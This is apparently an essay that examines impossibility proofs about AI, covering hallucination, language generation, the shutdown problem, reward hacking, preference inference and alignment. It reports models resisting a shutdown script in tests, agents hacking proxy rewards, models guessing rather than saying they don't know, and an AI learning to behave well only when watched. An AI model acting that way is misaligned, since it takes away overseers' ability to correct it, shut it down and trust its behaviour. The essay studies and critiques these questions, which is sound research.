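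1. Take any set of models that a program can list, such as all those that run in polynomial time. Number them, counting each stage of training as a separate model.
2. Number all possible questions.
3. Let the correct answer to question i be something other than what model i answers.
4. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the construction looks like this:

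| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold, so each model is wrong about the question with its own number. But if question 0 is "Is a shark a fish?", the answer is yes, whatever model 0 outputs. The theorem shows that for every model there is some possible truth it gets wrong. Concluding that models must be wrong about the actual world requires assuming that the truth might be any function a program can compute. This assumption resembles Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain, which covers even combinations of rankings that never occur.

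Xu and colleagues connect the theorem to real models by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. They are right in that someone could ask a model a question whose correct answer depends on the model's own output, as Panigrahy and Sharan's program Q does. But the diagonal construction gives no reason to expect mistakes about sharks. Xu and colleagues also name more natural problems, such as listing all strings of a given length, but the obstacle there is again time, and a model that runs out of time could output a message saying so.

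A stronger version of the theorem makes the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to i. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later one. A model can still make very few mistakes in practice. If people ask each question with some fixed frequency, a finite list of questions makes up at least 99.9% of what they ask. A model that answers everything on this list correctly makes at most one mistake per 1,000 questions, even if it is wrong about all the others. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes a similar view. It compares the theorem to the fact that computers cannot compute most mathematical functions but are still useful.

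Another premise is the definition of hallucination, which includes "I don't know" because it differs from the correct answer. In a side note, Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but say that one that answers even one new question will hallucinate "in some formal world". By that standard, a pocket calculator also hallucinates, because its answer of 11 to 3 + 8 is wrong in a formal world where the correct answer is 12.

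Xu and colleagues add that their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a database or other tools. Yet they conclude that it is impossible to eliminate hallucination in real language models, many of which use such tools.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the demand for an answer more openly. It says a model faced with an undecidable problem is in an "impossible dilemma", because refusing to answer reveals incompleteness and answering leads to hallucination. But only answering involves making something up. The checker for the hospital's drug pumps can avoid ever approving an unsafe program because it is allowed to be incomplete.

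### Facts that appear only once

The diagonal proof does not establish how often a model will hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate, using an estimate that goes back to Turing. For example, if 20 of the last 100 birds a birdwatcher recorded belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

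They apply this to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose that the training data contain no errors and that 20% of the facts in them appear only once. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. About 20% of the facts in new text will be ones that the training data did not contain.
2. A calibrated model produces new statements about as often as real text does, so about 20% of its statements will be new.
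3. The model cannot tell which new statements are true, because the facts are arbitrary.
4. Far more of the possible statements are false than true, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

The hallucination rate is therefore at least the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections. One correction depends on the size of the training data. The other is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is tiny for detailed statements about people's lunches. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so this correction is 300/364, or about 82%. If only 20% of birthdays appear once, the lower bound is negative and doesn't rule out a hallucination rate of zero.

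*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) improved the bound and extended it to models that answer questions. For birthdays, the correction falls to 2/364. If 20% of ten billion training examples appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model almost certainly has an error rate of at least 19%.

The original bound also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such a condition, the bound becomes vacuous once the training data are large enough. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) studied experimentally how one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination are related. The exact numbers varied a great deal between models and datasets, so they relied only on the general pattern.

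The bound gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala note that most books and articles should appear there more than once, so the invented references that chatbots became notorious for must have some other cause.

Calibration is the most important premise. Kalai and Vempala use the term to mean that a model's statements match the statistics of real text, not that the model admits when it is unsure. A model could be calibrated in the weather forecaster's sense, rating its own confidence accurately, and still refuse to guess. But a model that stays silent about people's lunches writes about them less often than people do, so it is miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, even though nobody would consider that a fault.

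Calibration tends to be a by-product of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues explain that if the model gave a large group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that group down would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to do so. Later training has other aims and can make the model less calibrated, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Their title includes the premise of calibration, but shortening it to "language models must hallucinate" leaves that premise out.

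### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces. As a counterexample, they describe a model with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. This model never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated.

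This system would be a poor assistant, but it is enough to show that the proof depends on the assumption that the model is calibrated. It doesn't show that a model can answer as many questions as people want without ever making a mistake. For that, the model would also need a reliable way to detect when it can't answer correctly.

The countermodel also raises the question of why models still guess after developers have trained them to be helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses a random date has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while a model that admits ignorance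 has none.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly without guessing and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One responds "I don't know" to those 40, and the other always guesses.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 1 point off per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
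| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 44 |

On average, guessing earns 12 extra points under the usual rule, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to prefer the model that makes 28 mistakes. Subtracting a point for each mistake reverses the models' order.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A wrong answer then loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. Someone with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t.

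This account of the incentives is convincing, though it does not measure how much of the guessing they cause. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that incentives matter. It reports that moderately rewarding models for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

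Abstaining loses some correct answers, because a model that is unsure may be right. In the example above, the model that admits ignorance gives up 12 correct answers to avoid 28 wrong ones. That is worthwhile for medical advice, but perhaps not for someone who wants ideas for a crossword and can check each one. A model can also decline unnecessarily. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older OpenAI models on 50 questions, some of which they should not have answered. When instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating altogether, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, which is at most five questions in this small test.

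Neither Kalai and Vempala's bound nor the diagonal proof establishes how large this downside has to be. That depends on how well a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity contains some information about this. Giving a model more steps can also let it work out an answer it would otherwise guess. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

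### Identifying a language and producing it

Even a sound proof can be about the wrong task. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, whose results Xu and colleagues adapt, studied a game in which a learner has to identify an unknown language from examples. A language here is a set of strings, or of anything else that can be listed. An adversary secretly chooses a language K from a list the learner knows and reveals its members one at a time, so that each eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which language K is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

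Gold proved that for many lists no learner can be sure of success. Suppose the list contains the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and also, for each m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set of whole numbers from −m upwards. The adversary can proceed like this:

1. Reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards".
2. Reveal −1, then continue with higher numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards".
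3. Reveal −2, and carry on in the same way.

If at some stage the learner never makes the guess the adversary is waiting for, the adversary keeps revealing numbers from the current set, and the learner never identifies that set. If the learner always eventually makes the guess, the adversary reveals every whole number, and the learner keeps changing its guess forever. Either way, the learner fails to identify some language on the list.

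A language model does not need to identify a language to write valid sentences in it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) therefore keeps the adversary and the list but changes the learner's task to producing new members of K. In the example with numbers, the learner can name the number one higher than the highest it has seen, which belongs to every set on the list that fits the examples. It is right from the first turn, though it may never find out which set the adversary chose.

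They proved that some learner can succeed at this task for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the languages have to be infinite, since otherwise the learner might run out of new members. Success again means making no mistakes after some point.

A learner that always uses the first language on the list that fits the examples can fail. Suppose the list begins with all whole numbers, then the even numbers, then the multiples of 4, and that K is the even numbers. The whole numbers will always fit, so the learner may name odd numbers forever. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises, the learner instead considers the first n languages after n examples. It keeps those that fit the examples and lie wholly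 inside every earlier language that fits, then produces a new member of the last one kept. If it has seen 4, 8 and 12, it uses the multiples of 4 and might say 16, which is valid. When 6 appears, it drops the multiples of 4 and uses the even numbers, unless a language further down the list qualifies.

The method works because only finitely many languages come before K on the list, and each one that doesn't contain all of K eventually fails to fit some example. After that, every earlier language that still fits contains K, so the learner keeps K. Any later language it keeps lies inside K, so whatever it produces is valid.

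This result shows that Gold's theorem is no obstacle to producing valid text, because the theorem only rules out identifying the language. It doesn't prove that developers can build a chatbot that never hallucinates. The learner may make any finite number of mistakes first, and it can't tell when it has made the last one. A valid string also isn't necessarily a correct answer to a question.

A cautious learner may use smaller and smaller languages inside K and ignore most of what K contains. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied learners that must also have breadth, meaning that they leave out no part of the language. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Charikar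 and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently studied the same trade-off with a somewhat different definition of leaving nothing out.

The example with numbers shows why the impossibility comes back. Suppose the learner must eventually be able to produce every new number in K and no others. Anyone who knew which numbers it could produce would then know K, so the learner would in effect have identified K, which the adversary's strategy prevents.

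Kalai and Vempala's calibration premise also requires a kind of breadth, because the model must produce new facts as often as real text does. Someone who asks a single question doesn't need breadth, because one correct answer is enough. A doctor who asks for every known side effect of a drug needs a complete answer, but neither theorem rules that out, because the list is finite and the model can look it up.

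## Proofs about shutdown, rewards and values

Other proofs about AI rest on assumptions about what an agent wants, how well its reward matches its designers' aims, or how training selects it. Mathematics alone can rarely show whether these assumptions are true.

### Why an agent might interfere with its off switch

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why this is hard. When he writes of an agent's beliefs and preferences, he means only that it acts as if it had them.

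In the setting of the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose it puts the chance of shutdown at 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries prevention and 90% if it tries to cause the pressing. Its choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
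|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever other options it has |
| Backward induction | It thinks at least one step ahead and counts what it expects to do next as part of what an action leads to |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it |
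| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y |

Suppose the agent would rather keep running. By backward induction, it treats each action as a gamble between running and shutting down. It doesn't mind having tampered, so it values running the same after all three actions, and likewise for shutting down. Only the odds differ, so it prefers a 90% chance of running to a 50% chance. Under the remaining conditions, these comparisons can be combined to show that the agent tries to prevent shutdown. For the same reasons, an agent that would rather shut down tries to cause shutdown.

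A useful agent might have no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem makes this unlikely for agents whose preferences are complete, with ties allowed, as Arrow required of group rankings. The theorem also assumes option set independence and transitivity. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it ranks Y below anything better than X and above anything worse than X.

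Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, it can find from 0 to 5 facts in either, and it prefers more facts when comparing runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If a short run with 3 facts is exactly as good as a long run with 2, then a short run with 4 facts must be better than that long run. Each long run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. The first theorem applies whenever the button determines which run in such a pair the agent gets.

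Tampering usually takes time and effort, which might be enough to deter the agent. The third theorem addresses this possibility. It keeps the assumptions of option set independence, transitivity and completeness, and adds that two histories are equally good if the agent achieves the same at every step and shuts down at the same time. It also assumes patience, a willingness to give up something now for more later. An agent that meets these conditions will sometimes sacrifice earlier gains to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

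For example, suppose that the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down at the second step and finding nothing at that step and then shutting down. Then it will give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and find 101.

Developers could try to make the third condition in the table false by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, make threats or build a decoy. Or its dislike of tampering might be strong enough in training but too weak when it has much more to gain from tampering.

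### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley was already exploring another way out in 2024, which is to give up completeness. *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* calls this the most promising option. Someone who can't choose between becoming a violinist and becoming a surgeon may still be unable to choose if the surgeon's salary rises by £100. If she had found the two careers exactly equally good, she would now choose surgery. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap.

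Suppose the fact-finder has preferences only between runs of the same length. It still prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are long or both are short, but it has no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix a long run with a short one. These preferences are transitive and need not depend on the other options available, so this countermodel shows that the second theorem needs completeness. The argument about 101 facts also fails, because it requires the fact-finder to find two runs of different lengths equally good. And since the fact-finder has no preference between running and shutting down, the condition "better chances" gives it no preference about how likely each is.

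In an online discussion of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley explains that the aim is an agent with no preference among its actions when it can influence only the chance of shutdown. But an agent with no preference between leaving the button alone and blocking it might block it at random. Ruling that out requires a further premise about how the agent chooses, for instance that it compares what it would achieve for each possible length of time before shutdown and ignores how likely each length is.

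Suppose that, with the earlier odds, leaving the button alone yields 3 facts in a short run and 6 in a long one, and blocking it yields one fact fewer in either case. An ordinary agent that maximises its expected number of facts gets 4.5 by leaving the button alone and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 by blocking it, so it blocks. An agent that compares the options separately for each run length leaves the button alone, because 3 is more than 2 and 6 is more than 5.

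*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grids where stepping on a button made the game last longer. The reward discouraged the agents from always choosing the same length. The researchers scored the agents for neutrality, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely, and for usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects given the game's length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

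Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that always extends the game collects 100 coins. A neutral agent, which extends half its games, averages 50.5 but still gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss matters when people would be glad for the agent to keep working. But when extending the game means dodging a shutdown, the designers wanted an agent that was unwilling to do it. They would then have more reason to worry that a perfectly neutral agent still delays the end of half its games when it gives up nothing by doing so.

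Other designs violate other conditions. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* describes an agent that gets no utility from any action that affects the chance of the button being pressed. The paper notes that this agent is not a counterexample to Thornley's theorems, because it violates one of their conditions. The agent does disprove the careless summary that no agent can leave its button alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person, and it also favours incomplete preferences.

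### What a request changes

Thorstad thinks the first theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that wants to avoid harm may then prefer to shut down. An agent that also cares about people's wishes is not indifferent between obeying the request and blocking the button, so it violates the third condition.

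Both replies assume that the agent cares about people. The request would tell a machine that only counts facts that people object, but this would give it no reason to settle for fewer facts. Thorstad accepts that Thornley's supporters could assume the agent doesn't care about people, but says they have to argue for it. Thornley argues that it is hard to make AI that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that an AI that sometimes fails to do so could still be far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They disagree about what training produces, which the theorem can't settle.

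Thorstad reports a test that bears on the disagreement. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. After an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by also telling them how to comply.

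So what these models did depended heavily on what people asked of them, as Thorstad would expect. But they were tested on only one harmless task, and all of them date from 2025. The results also don't establish that the models met Thornley's conditions, because a model might continue because it was told to finish the problems, without having stable preferences about being switched off.

### Rewards that nobody can game

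Developers often train an agent with a reward function, which scores each action it might take in each situation. The score may be a poor substitute, or proxy, for what the developers want. In one boat-racing game, the agent drove its boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of following the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy makes such behaviour impossible.

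A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected value of one and lower that of the other. Suppose a homeowner wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values all three equally. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's are an unhackable pair. If it gets a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot can gain a point by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which leaves the owner worse off.

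That example allows only policies that definitely clean a room or definitely don't. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every policy is available, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy as equally good. The same is true of any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to it. Their abstract omits the exception for functions with the same ranking. Taken literally, its claim is false, because a reward function and twice that function are also unhackable.

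Three options are enough to show why random policies matter:

| | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1.5 |
| c | 2 | 2 |
| a with 40% probability, c with 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the agent has to pick a, b or c outright, no switch raises one value and lowers the other. But moving from b to the mixture in the last row raises the proxy from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1.2. Moving from b to any mixture of a and c that gives c a probability between 50% and 75% has the same effect. This can be prevented only if b's true value is exactly 1, halfway between a and c, as it is on the proxy. Once mixtures are available, the proxy has to match the true values in the relative sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

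Skalse and colleagues reach the opposite result for finitely many policies. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not rate them all the same. For example, if b had a true value of 2 in the table, b and c would have equal true values but c would have a higher proxy value, and no switch among the three pure options would raise one reward and lower the other.

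This second theorem also needed a correction. As originally stated, it covers any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, but it fails when there are exactly two policies and the true reward prefers one. A proxy that doesn't rate them equally either agrees with the true reward, so its ranking is the same, or disagrees, so the pair of rewards is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing premise. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one straight line. This excludes sets of two policies, since two points always lie on a line.

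A guarantee that covers only a few policies is easy to mistake for a broader one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one according to that reward and a reference policy. The proof doesn't cover the other policies that training might produce.

Skalse and colleagues also show that it doesn't help to restrict the agent to policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy, or that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. But the definition counts even a tiny loss of true value as hacking. If the agent switches from always choosing b to choosing b 99% of the time and the mixture 1% of the time, the proxy rises to 1.002 and the true value falls to 1.497, a loss of 0.2%. An agent that fully maximises this proxy chooses c, which also has the highest true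 value.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair may never lead to hacking in practice. Their example is a dishwashing robot, which is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, even though doing so would score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. Yet they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That follows only if safety means that the true value can never fall at all. Finding out how often serious hacking happens requires experiments, such as those Pan and colleagues ran in 2022, which found hacking in five of nine settings.

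### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

Developers could have a machine infer a reward function from how people behave, instead of writing one by hand. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour does not determine the answer, and argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

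The proof represents a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. Perfect knowledge of the person's policy only narrows the possibilities to pairs that would produce it. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and always yield that policy.

Suppose a woman orders tea every morning. The obvious explanation is that she likes tea and chooses sensibly. But the same behaviour fits three odder ones:

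- She has no preferences and orders tea whatever the reward.
- Her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She hates tea and always picks the worst option available.

Scientists often choose among such rivals by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that produces her policy also describes that policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first two odd explanations need little beyond a description of the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. The third is the obvious explanation with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, which makes the program only slightly longer.

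The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has the code "0" and all the others are very long. So the proof assumes a reasonable language, one in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. That assumption is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

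Small differences in program length also matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra binary digit. If the two minus signs add ten digits, the woman who hates tea is about a thousand times less probable than the woman who likes it. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the two programs have comparable lengths. The first two odd explanations are a more serious problem if they are simpler than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that they are, because a sensible account has to specify when and how strongly each human bias operates. But they state this as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human judgements about what is rational and by a long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory.

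They propose adding assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify, which they call normative assumptions. If the machine assumes that people usually choose what they like better, it can infer that the woman who orders tea probably likes it. Many existing methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. That assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic, as when the digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for chocolate. A better assumption would describe such biases.

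Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answering is behaviour too, and the machine still has to assume that people usually know what they want and answer sincerely. But people often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions. Designers could try to build the same assumptions into a machine.

### When safe systems have zero volume

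The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further, claiming that aligning AI by machine learning is logically impossible. It begins with a supposed paradox. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach a rule they need comprehensive examples, which they could produce only if they already had the list. The weak premise is that the examples must be comprehensive. If that were true, nobody could train a program to read handwriting without first listing every way to write each letter.

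Yao counts a policy as perfectly safe only if it produces no harm on any possible input. He defends this standard by arguing that more capable systems could do more damage, so society will accept only a smaller chance of catastrophe from them, and the acceptable error rate must approach zero as capability grows without limit. But a rate that approaches zero in this way could still be above zero for a system of any given capability.

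The argument also depends on how Yao defines an error. Any harmful output counts as an error, but only harm above some threshold counts as a catastrophe. Suppose an assistant is rude in 1% of conversations and never does anything worse, however capable it becomes. Its error rate is 1%, but its chance of causing a catastrophe is zero, so a stricter limit on catastrophes would not require it to make fewer errors. Yao's conclusion therefore needs the extra premise that even the smallest error rate brings some risk of catastrophe.

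Yao's best-known kind of argument is geometric. He claims that if even one safety rule depends on context missing from the training data, the set of safe policies has measure zero. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area on a dartboard. A dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on a given line, and Yao compares finding a safe system to hitting an "infinitely thin target". This comparison assumes that training picks a system the way a random throw picks a point on the board.

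This reasoning fails because training can reliably reach a set of measure zero. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, x and y, and is safe only if x = y. The safe settings form a line, so they have measure zero, and a random choice would almost never produce a safe model. But suppose the model is trained to reduce (x − y)² by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts both numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a suitable step size, a single step from x = 3 and y = 1 brings both to 2, and the same step size takes every other starting point to the line in one step.

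Developers don't have a formula for safety as simple as (x − y)². That is a real obstacle to training a safe system, but it is unrelated to the volume of the safe set. The exact settings that training ends with are a single point, which also has measure zero, yet training still reaches them.

Allowing a small error can turn a safe set of zero volume into one with positive volume. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1. If the model is safe only when they are equal, the safe settings have zero volume, but if it is also safe when they differ by at most 0.01, about 2% of all settings are safe. Yao claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for zero error carry over to small errors. This example shows that the claim can't hold for measure-zero results in general.

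His second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), makes a related mistake. A universal approximator is a type of system, such as a neural network, that can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Yao argues that almost every smooth function is full of "catastrophes", so a large network chosen at random will be too, and concludes that every useful network must fail catastrophically. Even if the claim about random networks is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because developers don't use random networks. A type of network that can imitate any continuous function can also imitate one that always outputs "no", so belonging to that type doesn't by itself make a network fail catastrophically.

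The word "catastrophe" also changes meaning. In the mathematics Yao uses, it refers to places where a function's behaviour changes sharply. A thermostat that turns on the heating at exactly 19 °C has such a place, but this isn't a disaster. Yao gives a better reason for concern when he cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. They show that many networks are fragile, but not that every useful network is unsafe.

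Some more careful arguments also count possible systems. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states. Suppose shutting down is best under the reward function the agent has learned. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for another state the agent can keep returning to gives a second reward function, under which shutting down is no longer best if the agent is patient enough. Both functions fit the training equally well because training never covered either state. With nine such states, shutting down is best for at most about one in ten of these reward functions.

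The conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown depends on assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one and could think of many ways to steal it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. What is true of most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave. The shutdown theorem still raises a possibility that can be tested. If training included few requests to shut down, what the agent learned may carry over badly to such requests.

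### "AI Alignment Is Impossible"

In 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, an essay by a philosopher who specialises in the foundations of moral reasoning. Its argument uses no mathematics beyond the fact that many rules fit the same data. It can be set out like this:

1. AI will refrain from killing everyone only if it is unable to do so or cares enough about people not to.
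2. Developers are working to make AI so capable that it will be able to.
3. AI could come to care about people only by reasoning its way to morality or by training with rewards and punishments.
4. Reasoning can't produce concern for people in an agent that has none to begin with.
5. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many principles of action.
6. So training can't be relied on to produce concern for people.
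7. So alignment is impossible.

The fourth premise comes from David Hume, who held that no description of the world by itself implies how anyone should act. Followers of Kant would dispute it, but even if it is true, the third premise leaves out a combination of the two routes. Training might produce some concern for people, and reasoning might then extend it to new cases. According to the essay, human morality works this way, with reasoning guiding an inborn sympathy. That sympathy evolved over a finite number of lives, so a finite process can produce concern for others, although this doesn't show that training an AI would.

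The fifth premise is true, but the sixth step does not follow from it. The same reasoning would show that nobody can train a program to recognise cats, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of pictures. In the essay's example, an AI learns not to pave over Phoenix for a solar farm and then paves over Tucson instead. Such a rule fits the training, but expecting an AI to learn it requires Krakovna and Kramár's premise that training has no tendency to favour some fitting rules over others. If "relied on" means that the training data logically guarantee good behaviour, the sixth step does follow, but the seventh doesn't, because an AI can be aligned without such a guarantee.

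In the essay's better example, developers punish an AI for bad behaviour in tests, hoping that it learns "Don't do bad things", but it might learn "Don't get caught" instead. Unlike the rule about Tucson, this rule is simple and natural, and it leads to the same behaviour as the intended one whenever the AI detects that people are watching. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules. Developers would need tests that the AI doesn't recognise as tests, or evidence about how it reaches its decisions.

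## Finding the responsible premise and deciding how far to doubt it

When the *Persuasion* essay's argument is set out in seven steps, the sixth is visibly weak. Most impossibility proofs are longer, and a reader who suspects a doubtful premise may not know where to look. Logic provides a routine for narrowing the search, and probability theory helps the reader decide how much the proof should change their mind.

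### Deleting premises one at a time

The first step is to set P aside and check whether the auxiliary premises are consistent on their own. If they already contradict one another, the contradiction in the proof is no evidence against P. Aristotle called the fault of rejecting P on that basis false cause.

If they pass, we test each premise in turn, including P. We remove it and check whether the remaining premises still contradict one another. If they do, we leave it out for good. Otherwise, we put it back. The premises left at the end form a minimal inconsistent set.

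Here are four statements about an island that gets its post by ferry: "the ferry sailed this morning" (p), "if the ferry sailed, the post arrived" (p → q), "the post did not arrive" (not-q), and "today is Tuesday" (r).

| Remove | A case in which the other three are true | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| p | no ferry and no post, on a Tuesday | put it back |
| p → q | the ferry sailed without the post, on a Tuesday | put it back |
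| not-q | the ferry sailed and brought the post, on a Tuesday | put it back |
| r | none | leave it out |

One pass is enough because a premise is put back only if the others are consistent without it, and removing more premises from a consistent set cannot create a contradiction.

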